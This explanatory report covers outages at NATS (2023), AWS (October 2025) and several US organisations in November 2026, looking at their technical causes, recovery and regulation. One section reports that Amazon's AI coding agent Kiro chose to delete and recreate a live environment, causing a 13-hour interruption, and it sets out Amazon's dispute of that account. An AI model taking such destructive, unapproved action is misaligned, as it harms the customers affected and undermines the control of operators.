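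That solved the problem, although nobody yet knew what was wrong with the plan. A login failure then delayed the restart. The engineers had first started the server that lacked the password database, so it could not verify the specialist's correct password. The processor handled its first test plans at 13:26.

**13:32 to 14:32.** Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 after further tests. NATS (2023) explained the route error in its preliminary report, issued on 4 September.

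### Whether an earlier call would have helped

Frequentis Comsoft, the system's manufacturer, told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help. If so, the main question is why NATS took four hours to ask for that help. Once NATS asked, Frequentis Comsoft found a solution within 20 minutes according to NATS, or 30 according to Frequentis Comsoft.

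The engineers had followed the escalation procedure, but it had no time limits and gave no guidance on skipping a level. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, and the engineers had no shared document with the suppliers' contact details. During the management calls, colleagues suggested calling in more expertise, but the team stayed focused on fixing the fault.

NATS calculates that if the specialist had already been on site, the solution would have come at about 11:23, still too late to avoid restricting traffic. But this assumes that the engineers would have worked through every other step before calling the manufacturer. If they had called the manufacturer at 09:06, along with the specialist, and the repair had taken the same 108 minutes, automatic processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before the first restrictions took effect. That is probably optimistic,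 because NATS had already ruled out some causes by the time it called the manufacturer. Still, calling the manufacturer sooner could have saved more time than having the specialist on site.

Better documentation might also have helped. NATS has about 270 systems and keeps thorough records on each, but had no readily available map of how they connect. It classed the lack of a map as a minor finding and described keeping one up to date as "effectively impossible". The panel wanted it treated as a major finding. That seems right for this incident, because the engineers lost hours to a misunderstanding about how two systems were linked.

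### Controlling traffic with typed flight plans

NATS's system stores the next four hours of flight plans, so controllers still had data when the processor stopped. But the stored plans went out of date, much as Southwest's crew records did, because aircraft changed speed, route or departure time. NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes for staff to enter by hand, so storing more hours of data would not help much.

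On a busy day the processor handles 700 to 800 plans an hour, while staff typing them in could manage about 60. They had seven terminals at Swanwick, but all the incoming data came out of a single printer, in a format they had to translate before typing. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two more terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor edits. The typists concentrated on aircraft already in the air, because controllers needed accurate data on those most urgently.

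To keep traffic within these limits, NATS capped flights at 360 an hour from 11:00, at 60 from 12:30 and at 30 from 13:00. The caps applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, since NATS could not hold back aircraft already in the air or coming from farther away. Staff also exempted 365 flights they judged they could handle safely. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

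iTnews puts the cancellations at more than 1,500 flights. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that these affected about 300,000 passengers, that another 95,000 had delays of over three hours and that at least 300,000 had shorter ones. The regulator worked these figures out from airport statistics. The panel had wanted to survey passengers directly, but the airlines refused to help.

The panel estimates that the failure cost airlines about £65 million, and £75 million to £100 million in total. iTnews cited an early Guardian figure of over £100 million for airlines alone. Early estimates deserve some caution, since Ryanair later cut its own from £15 million to £4.6 million.

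NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but airlines had already cancelled many flights. According to the tour operator and airline TUI, Gatwick was asking airlines at 12:30 to cancel 80% of their flights. Heathrow soon asked them to cancel all UK, Irish and European flights until 18:00. At 20:30 Gatwick expected only four arrivals an hour, instead of the usual 20 or so.

Airlines had to decide on cancellations without knowing how long the failure would last. NATS held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure began, and some smaller airports had learned of the failure from the BBC. Even so, almost everyone the panel consulted thought that delaying the cancellations would have made things worse for passengers.

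| | NATS |
|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 08:32 on 28 August 2023 |
| Cause found | 12:58 the same day for the stuck message; by 4 September for the route error; June 2024 for the check lost in 2021 |
| Service restored | 14:27 for automatic processing; 18:03 for unrestricted traffic |
| Backlog cleared | About 4 September, when Bristol Airport recorded the last effects of displaced crews and aircraft |

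### What the review recommended

NATS could hire more typists as a precaution. It estimates that it would need about 200 extra staff to match 80% of the processor's capacity during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, and expects that they would make more errors. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel agreed that this was not justified. This one failure cost as much as seven to nine years of the extra staffing, so the decision is less clear-cut on cost alone. But the typists would help only when flight-plan processing failed, and the processor had caused no delays in the previous five years.

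NATS also bore little of the cost. It expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, while airlines, airports and passengers paid most of the rest. The panel therefore asked the regulator to strengthen NATS's financial incentives to avoid such disruption, but did not recommend making NATS liable for everyone's losses.

This was one of the panel's 34 recommendations. The panel also asked NATS to match its engineering cover to the amount of traffic, warn airlines earlier, and review its software testing and its policy on running different software in backups. It recommended that the industry rehearse major failures regularly, and that the regulator consider lost capacity as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit. The regulator had audited neither the 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite because it judged, correctly, that they posed little safety risk, but that judgement didn't account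 for lost capacity, which was the harm that occurred.

NATS had made some changes before the panel reported. It filtered incoming messages immediately after the failure and installed a permanent software fix on the night of 18–19 September 2023. It also replaced its conference-call system, updated its guidance on the message switch and began reviewing its supplier contacts and the triggers for escalation. However, it disagreed with the panel on testing and saw no need to change how it specifies new software.

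The Civil Aviation Authority published the review in November 2024, according to its *NATS August 2023 failure review*. Several of the 34 recommendations were for the government and would need new laws, including one to let the regulator penalise airlines, without going to court, for breaching passengers' rights. NATS's report and the review were both finished before the review was published, so neither can show how many of the recommendations were later carried out.

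The September 2023 correction deals with this route error and similar ones. After NATS discovered the lost check, the regulator also committed to working with NATS to ensure that the processor can keep running when it meets an unforeseen error, which may be the most useful commitment.

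## Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025: automated repair processes in conflict

On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) left a central database without a network address. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents computers, storage and software to other companies over the internet. Its engineers restored the address in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours more because systems that depended on the database broke down as they tried to reconnect. The software was conventional automation. Later reports that AI coding tools contributed to outages at Amazon concern other incidents, and Amazon disputes them.

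The failure began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region, or group of data centres. All times below are Pacific, eight hours behind the UK.

### How the database lost its address

Programs on a network find each other by name. A domain name record works like an entry in a phone book, linking a name to the numerical addresses of the machines behind it. If the record is blank, a program that looks up the name can't reach those machines, even if they are working normally.

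The database, DynamoDB, stores tables for AWS's customers and for many of AWS's own services. Machines called load balancers distribute its incoming requests. AWS constantly adds and replaces them, so it needs software to keep hundreds of thousands of records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes two programs that do this. The planner regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic among the load balancers, and the enactor copies the plan into the records. AWS runs three enactors in separate parts of the region so that the others can carry on if one fails.

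An enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of names, retrying wherever another enactor is busy with the same record. On 19 October one enactor was unusually slow, and AWS does not explain why. The plan numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | What the programs did | Plan in the database's main record |
|---|---|---|
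| 1 | The slow enactor checked that plan 100 was newer than plan 99 and began to apply it | 99 |
| 2 | The planner wrote dozens of newer plans while the slow enactor kept retrying | 99 |
| 3 | A faster enactor applied plan 150 to every record | 150 |
| 4 | The slow enactor reached the main record and replaced plan 150 with plan 100 | 100 |
| 5 | The faster enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including plan 100 | None: the record was blank |

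This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. The slow enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by step 4. After step 5, no enactor could apply a new plan because the plan supposedly in use no longer existed, so people had to repair the record by hand.

The backup at NATS had failed because it did exactly what the main computer did, whereas AWS's enactors failed because one of them, running behind another, overwrote a newer plan with an older one. A single enactor working through one plan at a time could not have done this, so the extra enactors that protected AWS against one kind of failure made another possible. Perrow made the same point about safety devices, although AWS's three enactors may well have prevented other outages that nobody noticed.

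Faults like this are hard to find by testing. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026), an AWS engineer's account of a new bug-finding method, gives the example of Paxos, a procedure that several machines use to agree on a value. Three machines can process one round of Paxos in more than 90,000 different orders, even if no message goes missing. AWS now applies the bug-finding method to DynamoDB and is offering it to selected customers, so the company has a commercial reason to stress how hard such faults are to find.

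### Why restoring the address did not end the outage

Engineers traced the outage to the database's records by 00:38, within 50 minutes of its start. By 01:15 a temporary fix had reconnected some internal services, including tools the engineers needed for the rest of the repair. They restored the records at 02:25, and customers regained access to the database over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the old, blank entry.

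By then the trouble had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A program called the server manager keeps a "lease" on every physical server, a temporary record that lets it track what the server is doing. The program has to check each server every few minutes, using the database. During the outage these checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual computers already running were unaffected, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

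When the database came back, the server manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts expired before it could finish them, and every expired attempt added another to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

An example with invented numbers shows how a program with spare capacity can get stuck like this. Suppose the manager can handle 1,000 requests a minute and serves 5,000 servers. Each server needs a renewal every ten minutes, which makes only 500 requests a minute. A request expires after two minutes, but the manager still has to process it.

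After the outage, all 5,000 requests arrive together. The manager completes 2,000 in two minutes, and the other 3,000 expire. Those servers send new requests, but these wait behind the expired ones, which take three minutes to clear. By then the new requests have expired too. From then on, 3,000 more arrive every two minutes, faster than the manager can handle them, and each expires before the manager reaches it. The 2,000 servers that got leases soon lose them because their renewals join the same queue.

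Emptying the queue and admitting 500 servers a minute would solve the problem. The manager would have half its capacity left for renewals, and every server would have a lease within ten minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar, but not immediately, because they had no established procedure for this situation and feared making it worse. After trying several other measures, at 04:14 they limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines that ran the server manager, which emptied those machines' queues. Every server had a lease by 05:28. Southwest's mass cancellations had also succeeded by reducing incoming work.

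DynamoDB had failed in a similar way in September 2015. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, storage servers kept repeating requests that an overloaded internal service could not answer in time, and engineers had to pause the requests before they could repair the service. Brooker writes that subtle bugs tend to cluster in the code that handles errors and failures, which runs rarely. Recovering from a mass loss of leases relies on this kind of code.

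### Health checks that removed working machines

EC2 could start new virtual computers again from 05:28, but another program still had to send each one its network settings. That program had its own backlog and from 06:21 fell badly behind, so customers could start a computer and find it had no connection. Delivery of the settings returned to normal at 10:36.

The delay disrupted a system meant to protect customers from broken machines. AWS's network load balancers rely on automatic health checks, which take a machine out of service if it fails a test. New machines were going into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed tests even when they were healthy. They later passed and then failed again, so the software kept removing them and putting them back. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which then ran its tests late. The delays triggered an automatic failover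 that took more working capacity out of service.

Connection errors began at 05:30, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. Engineers stopped the errors at 09:36 by switching off the automatic failover.

Other services had meanwhile failed for a second time. From 07:04, the health checks removed machines from Lambda, which runs small programs on demand for customers, and Lambda could not easily launch replacements. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, had largely recovered from the database fault, but at the same time its callers began to hear busy tones or silence again. The original fault had struck while most Americans were asleep, but this consequence of it came during their working day, just after ten in the morning in New York.

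Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, took longest to recover. When the login credentials on one of its machines expire, its software requests a replacement machine. No replacements were available, so the software left whole databases out of use while it waited. AWS restored the last of these databases at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

The health checks and the Redshift software both respond to a suspect machine by removing it and using another. This is sensible for everyday faults, when most other machines are fine and a replacement is available. In a regional outage neither condition holds, and the repair can remove capacity that still works.

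To address this, AWS plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The cap applies no matter why the checks fail, so it should help even with faults that AWS hasn't anticipated. AWS also switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. For EC2, it promised to test lease recovery regularly and to limit incoming work more tightly as the queue grows.

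| | AWS |
|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 23:48 on 19 October 2025 |
| Cause found | 00:38 on 20 October for the blank record |
| Service restored | 02:40 on 20 October for the database; 14:20 for most other services |
| Backlog cleared | 14:15 on 20 October for delayed Lambda tasks; 04:05 on 21 October for the last Redshift databases; unknown for late parcels |

AWS recovered in hours, while Southwest and Delta needed about six days. One likely reason is that software can check a server's state in moments once the queue is moving, whereas the airlines had to find and move people.

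### Warehouses, deliveries and office software

Amazon's parcel business runs on AWS, so the outage reached its warehouses. A warehouse worker quoted by GeekWire reported a first "entire day of downtime", with ten hours on standby in case the system came back. Customers described late parcels and a cancelled grocery order. AfroTech, citing CNBC, reports that warehouse and delivery staff could not open internal tools and that the site independent sellers use to manage their Amazon business was offline. Invezz (2025) adds that users reported trouble with Relay, the app freight drivers use to manage their loads.

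Most of this evidence comes from individual posts and user reports. It doesn't include a count of late parcels, so the extent of the disruption to deliveries is unclear.

An earlier AWS outage, in December 2021, shows more clearly how a cloud failure stops deliveries. *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (Soper, 2021) reported that drivers could not get routes or packages and that Amazon had lost contact with them through its app. Vans stood idle even though drivers and parcels were available, because the drivers could not find out which parcels to take where.

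The October 2025 outage also disrupted office work. Built In's *AWS Went Down — and Took the Internet With It* reports that the messaging program Slack and the video-call program Zoom malfunctioned. It also lists Delta, United Airlines and Microsoft Teams as affected, but doesn't say how badly. In the UK, the outage affected the government's website, the tax authority and Lloyds Banking Group. The failure was a cascade inside AWS, but a common-cause failure for these organisations, which had little in common except a supplier.

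### What customers could see

Customers could tell within seconds that something was wrong but had little chance of working out what. For almost three hours they could not open or view support cases. AWS had prepared for this by making its support centre able to move to another region, and the move succeeded. But a program that holds account details then returned incorrect data, so the support centre locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that program if it failed to respond, but not if it returned incorrect data.

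Some error messages were misleading. Customers who tried to start virtual computers after 02:25 received an "insufficient capacity" error, which reads as if AWS had run out of machines. AWS had the machines, but its software could not use them without leases. This is a fairly clear example of opacity, since customers could not tell a shortage of servers from a shortage of up-to-date records about them.

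News of the recovery was also easy to misread. About three hours after the outage began, AWS said it was starting to recover, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Amazon cloud outage takes down many online services around the world* (2025). The database was recovering, but service was still not back to normal that afternoon, so a warehouse manager who relied on the announcement to plan the afternoon shift would have been misled.

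AWS commits to publishing a summary of the causes and its response after any failure with broad and significant effects. The October summary is coherent and unusually detailed, but AWS was describing its own mistakes and chose what to include.

InfoQ reported that the outage started a debate about whether companies should spread their systems across several regions or leave the public cloud. Using several regions would have helped many customers. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although changes were slow to copy to and from Virginia. But using several regions would not have protected customers completely, because some services in other regions relied on Virginia without their users knowing. For about an hour and a half, for example, Redshift customers in every region who signed in through AWS's central identity service could not run queries.

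### The disputed reports about AI coding tools

In February and March 2026, news organisations reported that AI coding tools had contributed to other outages at Amazon. The reports draw on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon rejects their main conclusion.

The first report concerned Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent that can change live systems. The Financial Times published the story late on 19 February, according to TechTarget. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the newspaper that AWS engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The second involved another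 tool, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon answered that the December interruption was brief and due to "user error" in setting the access controls. It affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal service.

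Much of the account is undisputed. Amazon does not dispute that AI tools were involved, though it called their involvement "a coincidence", and it said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to the Financial Times, the change did not require a second person's approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The dispute is about whether an engineer with the same permissions and no AI tool would have deleted the environment. Amazon argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The permissions did allow this, and narrower ones would have prevented the outage whoever made the decision. But that does not show that a person would have been equally likely to choose deletion. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and outsiders have no figures to check this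 claim.

The second set of reports concerned Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The newspaper had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone had deleted that reference from the second. *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the notes also described safeguards for such tools as "not yet fully established".

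Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also said that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

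Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of the incidents, which NDTV reports:

| Incident | Effect | Cause given in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Wrong delivery times at checkout; about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Amazon Q was one of the triggers |
| 5 March 2026 | 6.3 million lost orders | Someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process |

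If these figures are right, the incident linked to an AI tool accounts for about 2% of the orders lost on the two days. In the larger failure, people skipped a review. AI may still have played an indirect part, since NDTV also reports that engineers using AI now produce more code, which has strained the review process. But the documents, as reported, don't connect this strain to the change of 5 March.

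Accounts of Amazon's response conflict too. Fortune (2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval rules for engineers using AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day programme under which two people must review any change to about 335 critical systems. Amazon's statement and NDTV's account can both be true, because the two-person review applies whether or not an engineer used AI.

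AI tools were involved in at least two incidents at Amazon, one small and one costly. In both cases, people had given the tool too much freedom or relied too heavily on its advice. It is still unclear whether the tools made the incidents more likely. The reports are not relevant to the October outage, which AWS attributes entirely to the race condition and its consequences.

### What EU and UK rules require of cloud suppliers

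The strictest rules on shared cloud suppliers protect the financial system. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to list their technology contracts, assess how far they depend on one supplier and plan how they would leave it. EU financial supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

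These supervisors can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. It can be fined daily for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier, though this is hard to do when many banks could not leave it quickly. Inspections outside the EU, including in Virginia, where the enactors that failed in October were located, also require the supplier's consent and no objection from the host country.

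The UK has a similar scheme but has been slower to apply it. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate suppliers as critical to the financial sector. Under rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report major incidents to regulators and the financial firms affected. The testing duty might have exposed the lack of a procedure for recovering leases. However, these duties apply only to designated companies, and the Treasury had designated none when AWS failed. In January 2026 a committee of MPs urged the Treasury to make the first designations by the end of the year.

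Broader cybersecurity laws cover cloud suppliers whatever business their customers are in. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires these suppliers to manage risks to their systems and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, whether an accident or an attack, with a final report about a month later. The UK's 2018 regulations allow 72 hours for the first report, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would shorten to 24.

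None of these laws limits how many companies may rely on one supplier or requires a supplier to publish the full cause of an outage. They also leave compensation for lost business mainly to contracts. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to change cloud suppliers, but it allows up to two months' notice and normally another 30 days for the move, so it doesn't help during a day-long outage.

Logistics companies rent the same AWS services as banks, so they benefit indirectly if financial supervisors make AWS more reliable. NIS2 requires larger postal, courier and food-wholesale companies to plan how to keep their business running, but it does not generally cover road hauliers, warehouse operators or ordinary shops, which can therefore rely on AWS without any legal duty to plan for an outage.

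## The CSX breakdown and the outages of November 2026: one cause or coincidence

A computer breakdown disrupted the American freight railway CSX on 28 October 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, seven more large organisations in the United States had outages, among them Microsoft, the air traffic control network and the National Security Agency (NSA). The causes made public so far lie in conventional automation, not AI agents. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because AI models have been finding many security flaws and organisations have had to change their software quickly to fix them.

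### CSX and an earlier failure at Norfolk Southern

CSX runs trains across the eastern United States. The Toledo Blade reported the railroad's computer breakdown on the day it happened (*Computer breakdown disrupts CSX railroad operations*, 2026) and reported a day later that CSX was still restoring its systems (*CSX declares progress in restoring computer systems*, 2026). It is unclear what failed, how dispatchers moved trains in the meantime, how long the backlog lasted or what shippers lost.

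*Gains continue for U.S. weekly rail traffic* (Lassen, 2026) reports that US railways carried 514,080 carloads, containers and trailers in the week to 31 October, 3.5% more than a year earlier. Growth in the three previous weeks had averaged 7.8%. At that rate the railways would have carried about 21,000 more units, or 4% of the week's traffic. The CSX breakdown may account for some of this gap, but weekly growth varies for many reasons and the figures don't separate CSX from other railways.

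CSX's finance chief, Kevin Boone, later told investors that he expected strong freight volumes at the end of the year, according to MarketBeat's *CSX Sees Strong Year-End Freight Volumes, but Intermodal Losses Loom in 2027*. He also expected the company to write off about $60 million as it re-evaluated its technology projects and capital plan, though nothing connects this with the breakdown. Strong volumes don't show how much shippers lost, because a carload that arrives a week late still counts as one carload, even if a factory stood idle waiting for it.

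An earlier failure at Norfolk Southern, another large railway in the same region, is much better documented. On 28 August 2023, during a supplier's routine maintenance of the railway's data storage, a defect in the supplier's software disabled the main and recovery systems together, according to the company's statement in Air Freight News. This was a common-cause failure, like the one at NATS. Norfolk Southern had to park all its trains for most of the day.

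Norfolk Southern's computers were working again by 19:00, but the railway expected the effects to last at least a couple of weeks (AP, *Norfolk Southern is recovering from a hardware-related technology outage*, 2023). The company first called the outage hardware-related and said it had no sign of a cyberattack. It announced the software defect four days after the failure, according to Newsday (2023).

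Norfolk Southern then had its second outage in two months, which stopped its dispatching system and trains from a Friday evening until 01:30 on Saturday. FreightWaves' *System outage briefly halts Norfolk Southern train operations* reports that the railway suspected a defect in a supplier's product and said the two outages were unrelated. A company with access to all its own records can therefore have two large failures close together and find no link between them.

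### Seven outages in seven days

Most of the dates and causes in this table come from the Associated Press overview in WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The entry for Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records, comes from Protos's running log of the outages (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | What stopped working | Cause given |
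|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | A failure in a server upgrade and an older defect in a network fix |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and radio links; all departures nationwide | Data overload, still under investigation on 18 November |
| 13–14 | Workday | Clocking in and payroll for many workers | Not known |
| 16 | United Airlines | Applications that pilots use | A technical issue |
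| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which went through late | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

The Associated Press dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November. Protos and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, put it on Thursday the 12th. According to Deutscher, Microsoft found two bugs in its network software. One had gone unnoticed for three months, and the other appeared the day before the outage, which may explain the earlier date. The email service was down for nearly a day, and Protos adds that more than 80% of Microsoft 365's gateway servers stopped responding. The outage also broke the connectors that feed OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services, which caused some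 of that day's AI tool failures.

Accounts of United's outage differ too. Deutscher reports that the pilots' applications were offline for 30 minutes and that the outage affected fewer than 150 flights. Protos reports that the airline held or delayed departures for more than 90 minutes. Both could be right if departures took another hour to recover after the applications returned.

Counts of flights cancelled in the ground stop range from almost 6,500 to about 12,500, mainly because they end at different times. *US authorities lift nationwide flight ground stop after 4-hour disruption* (Guisbond, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure, as of 21:15 on Friday. Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights* gives nearly 10,000 as of 23:30. Lassen's *Amtrak booking system falters during airport ground stop* gives about 9,000 on Friday and another 3,900 on Saturday.

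Protos gives its figure of 12,500 for Friday alone. That is hard to believe, because only about 11,000 flights were due to leave US airports after 16:00, when the ground stop had just begun. Protos's figure is close to Lassen's total for the two days and probably covers both.

### How the air traffic network overloaded

The FAA has 20 centres that guide high-altitude traffic over the mainland United States. They receive radar data and talk to pilots over an old telecoms network. The defence company L3Harris operates the network and says it links more than 4,400 FAA facilities, according to Hindustan Times.

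At 15:36 Eastern time on 13 November, these links became unstable at centres across the country. The FAA stopped departures at 15:44, according to *Telecom outage triggers rare nationwide FAA ground stop, stranding travelers* (Rose, 2026), or at 15:54, according to AVweb's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The agency allowed departures again at 20:15. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the trouble began, and controllers landed them safely using radar and radio that worked only intermittently.

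IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports the FAA's preliminary account that excessive data flooded the network. Investigators identified two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. At El Dorado, L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs data through a network. The network stabilized after engineers disconnected both sites. The FAA then paused installation of that type of router and, as a precaution, switched off the relevant function on others.

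Some of the network's equipment was already running over capacity, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Once the extra data overwhelmed it, the failure spread to the network's backbone. If this is right, the ground stop was a cascading failure in a tightly coupled system, with no spare capacity to absorb a surge from one or two of its thousands of sites. Rose reports that officials could not yet explain why one router had affected such a wide area. Asked why the work took place on a busy afternoon, they said only that they had considered it routine.

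| | Norfolk Southern, 2023 | CSX | Microsoft | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 28 August | 28 October 2026 | 11 or 12 November 2026 | 15:36 on 13 November 2026 |
| Cause found | By 1 September | Unknown | By 18 November | Still under investigation on 18 November |
| Service restored | 19:00 the same day | Still in progress on 29 October | Nearly a day later | 20:15 the same day |
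| Backlog cleared | Unknown; the railway expected at least two weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; flight disruption continued until at least 15 November |

### Old equipment

Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed the FAA's old switches and routers and said none of the newly installed equipment had failed. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said the FAA had been "putting patches into the system" and that the new technology was "overwhelming the older system". The two accounts are compatible, because a new router can work correctly and still send more data than an old switch can handle.

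Duffy had a reason to stress the age of the equipment, since the administration was asking Congress for $50 billion in emergency funding to modernise air traffic control. Age alone also does not explain why the network failed that afternoon after running for years. The work at El Dorado is the obvious candidate, but the FAA had not confirmed it as the root cause by 18 November.

Old equipment explains even less about the other outages. Microsoft and Apple both blamed recent changes to their software, and neither mentioned ageing machines.

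### Hurried patching of flaws found by AI

A patch is a software change that corrects a flaw, often one that an attacker could use. Deutscher reports that AI models found thousands of such flaws over a few months in 2026, so administrators have had to install patches more often and with less time to prepare. Delaying a patch is also risky. Google has reported that hackers use language models to work out the flaw from a published patch, which they can then exploit on any computer that still lacks the patch.

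A rushed patch can cause an outage if its code contains a mistake or conflicts with another patch installed the same night. Installing it may also require restarting a computer that has run for months, and an old settings problem may keep that computer from starting again. A staged release catches many of these problems, as CrowdStrike's customers learned in 2024, but it leaves the last group of computers vulnerable for longer.

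The best evidence that this happened in November comes from Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and experts had called for urgent updates. Clayton told Fox News that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA itself mentioned only a temporary loss of service during scheduled routine maintenance and did not attribute it to AI. Installing patches is routine maintenance, so both accounts can be true. Clayton was well placed to know, but he was speaking on television on the day of the outage, and a technical report would be stronger evidence.

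The evidence for the other organisations is thin. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", which rules out an AI agent as the cause. But it did not say what the defective network fix was for, so the fix may still have been meant to close a flaw that AI had found. Microsoft had begun installing it over the summer, so it can't have been a response to October's PHP alert. Apple did not say whether its update concerned security. In the FAA's case, Mullin spoke of patches, but Duffy and the FAA described L3Harris replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable and fitting a new router, modernisation work that would have been necessary even without new security flaws.

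In November, AI also helped find a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. On 17 November, US authorities urged organisations to install the fix. That was too late to explain the outages of the previous days.

The NSA's outage is therefore the only one that an official has directly connected to flaws found by AI. The title of AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) goes further than this evidence supports, as does Clayton's broader claim, reported by Deutscher, that the disruptions occurred because companies are patching "on much larger scale" than before.

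Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more careful. He said the evidence "so far" pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, but he called his assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings. He was promoting an AI safety bill at the time.

In four of the seven outages, someone had recently changed the system or was working on it. This may be only weak support for the patching explanation, because changes caused large outages well before AI was finding flaws on this scale. Norfolk Southern's failure in 2023 began with maintenance, and CrowdStrike's in 2024 began with new detection rules.

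Extra patching could still explain the outages even if they had no fault in common. Suppose ten companies each install twice as many patches as usual in the same month, and two of them make unrelated mistakes that cause outages. An engineer who compared the two faults would find nothing in common, but without the extra patching there might have been only one outage. To test this, investigators would need to know how many changes each organisation made before and after the AI discoveries, and how often a change led to an outage.

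### Telling an accident from an attack

Officials rejected the idea of an attack within hours of the ground stop. Mullin said nothing indicated a cyberattack or a rogue AI, and Protos quotes him as "98%" certain there was no cyberattack. Clayton later said officials had looked closely at the other outages and reached the same conclusion. Microsoft, United, JPMorgan and Apple also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

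Protos quoted an unnamed Republican senator who doubted that the failures were a coincidence and said that if they were, it was the greatest "in the history of the world". Later in November, an unnamed source told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. The system handles publicly available intelligence, and no evidence connects the breach with the outages.

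Investigators look for different traces of an accident than of an attack. An accident often follows an authorised change, and engineers may be able to reproduce the fault by repeating that change on test equipment. After an attack, they may find a login from an unfamiliar place or a change that no employee admits to making. But an intruder with a stolen password can make a change that looks authorised, and one with enough access can delete the logs. So on the first evening, when few people have looked, finding no sign of an attack is weak evidence that there wasn't one. It is much stronger evidence after a full investigation.

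The FAA's evidence favours an accident. L3Harris was working at one of the two suspected sites, and the FAA considered the type of router risky enough to stop installing it. The recovery after engineers cut off the sites is less informative, because cutting them off would also have stopped a deliberate flood of data. IANS mentions no work at the Amarillo site, so that site's part in the overload is still unexplained.

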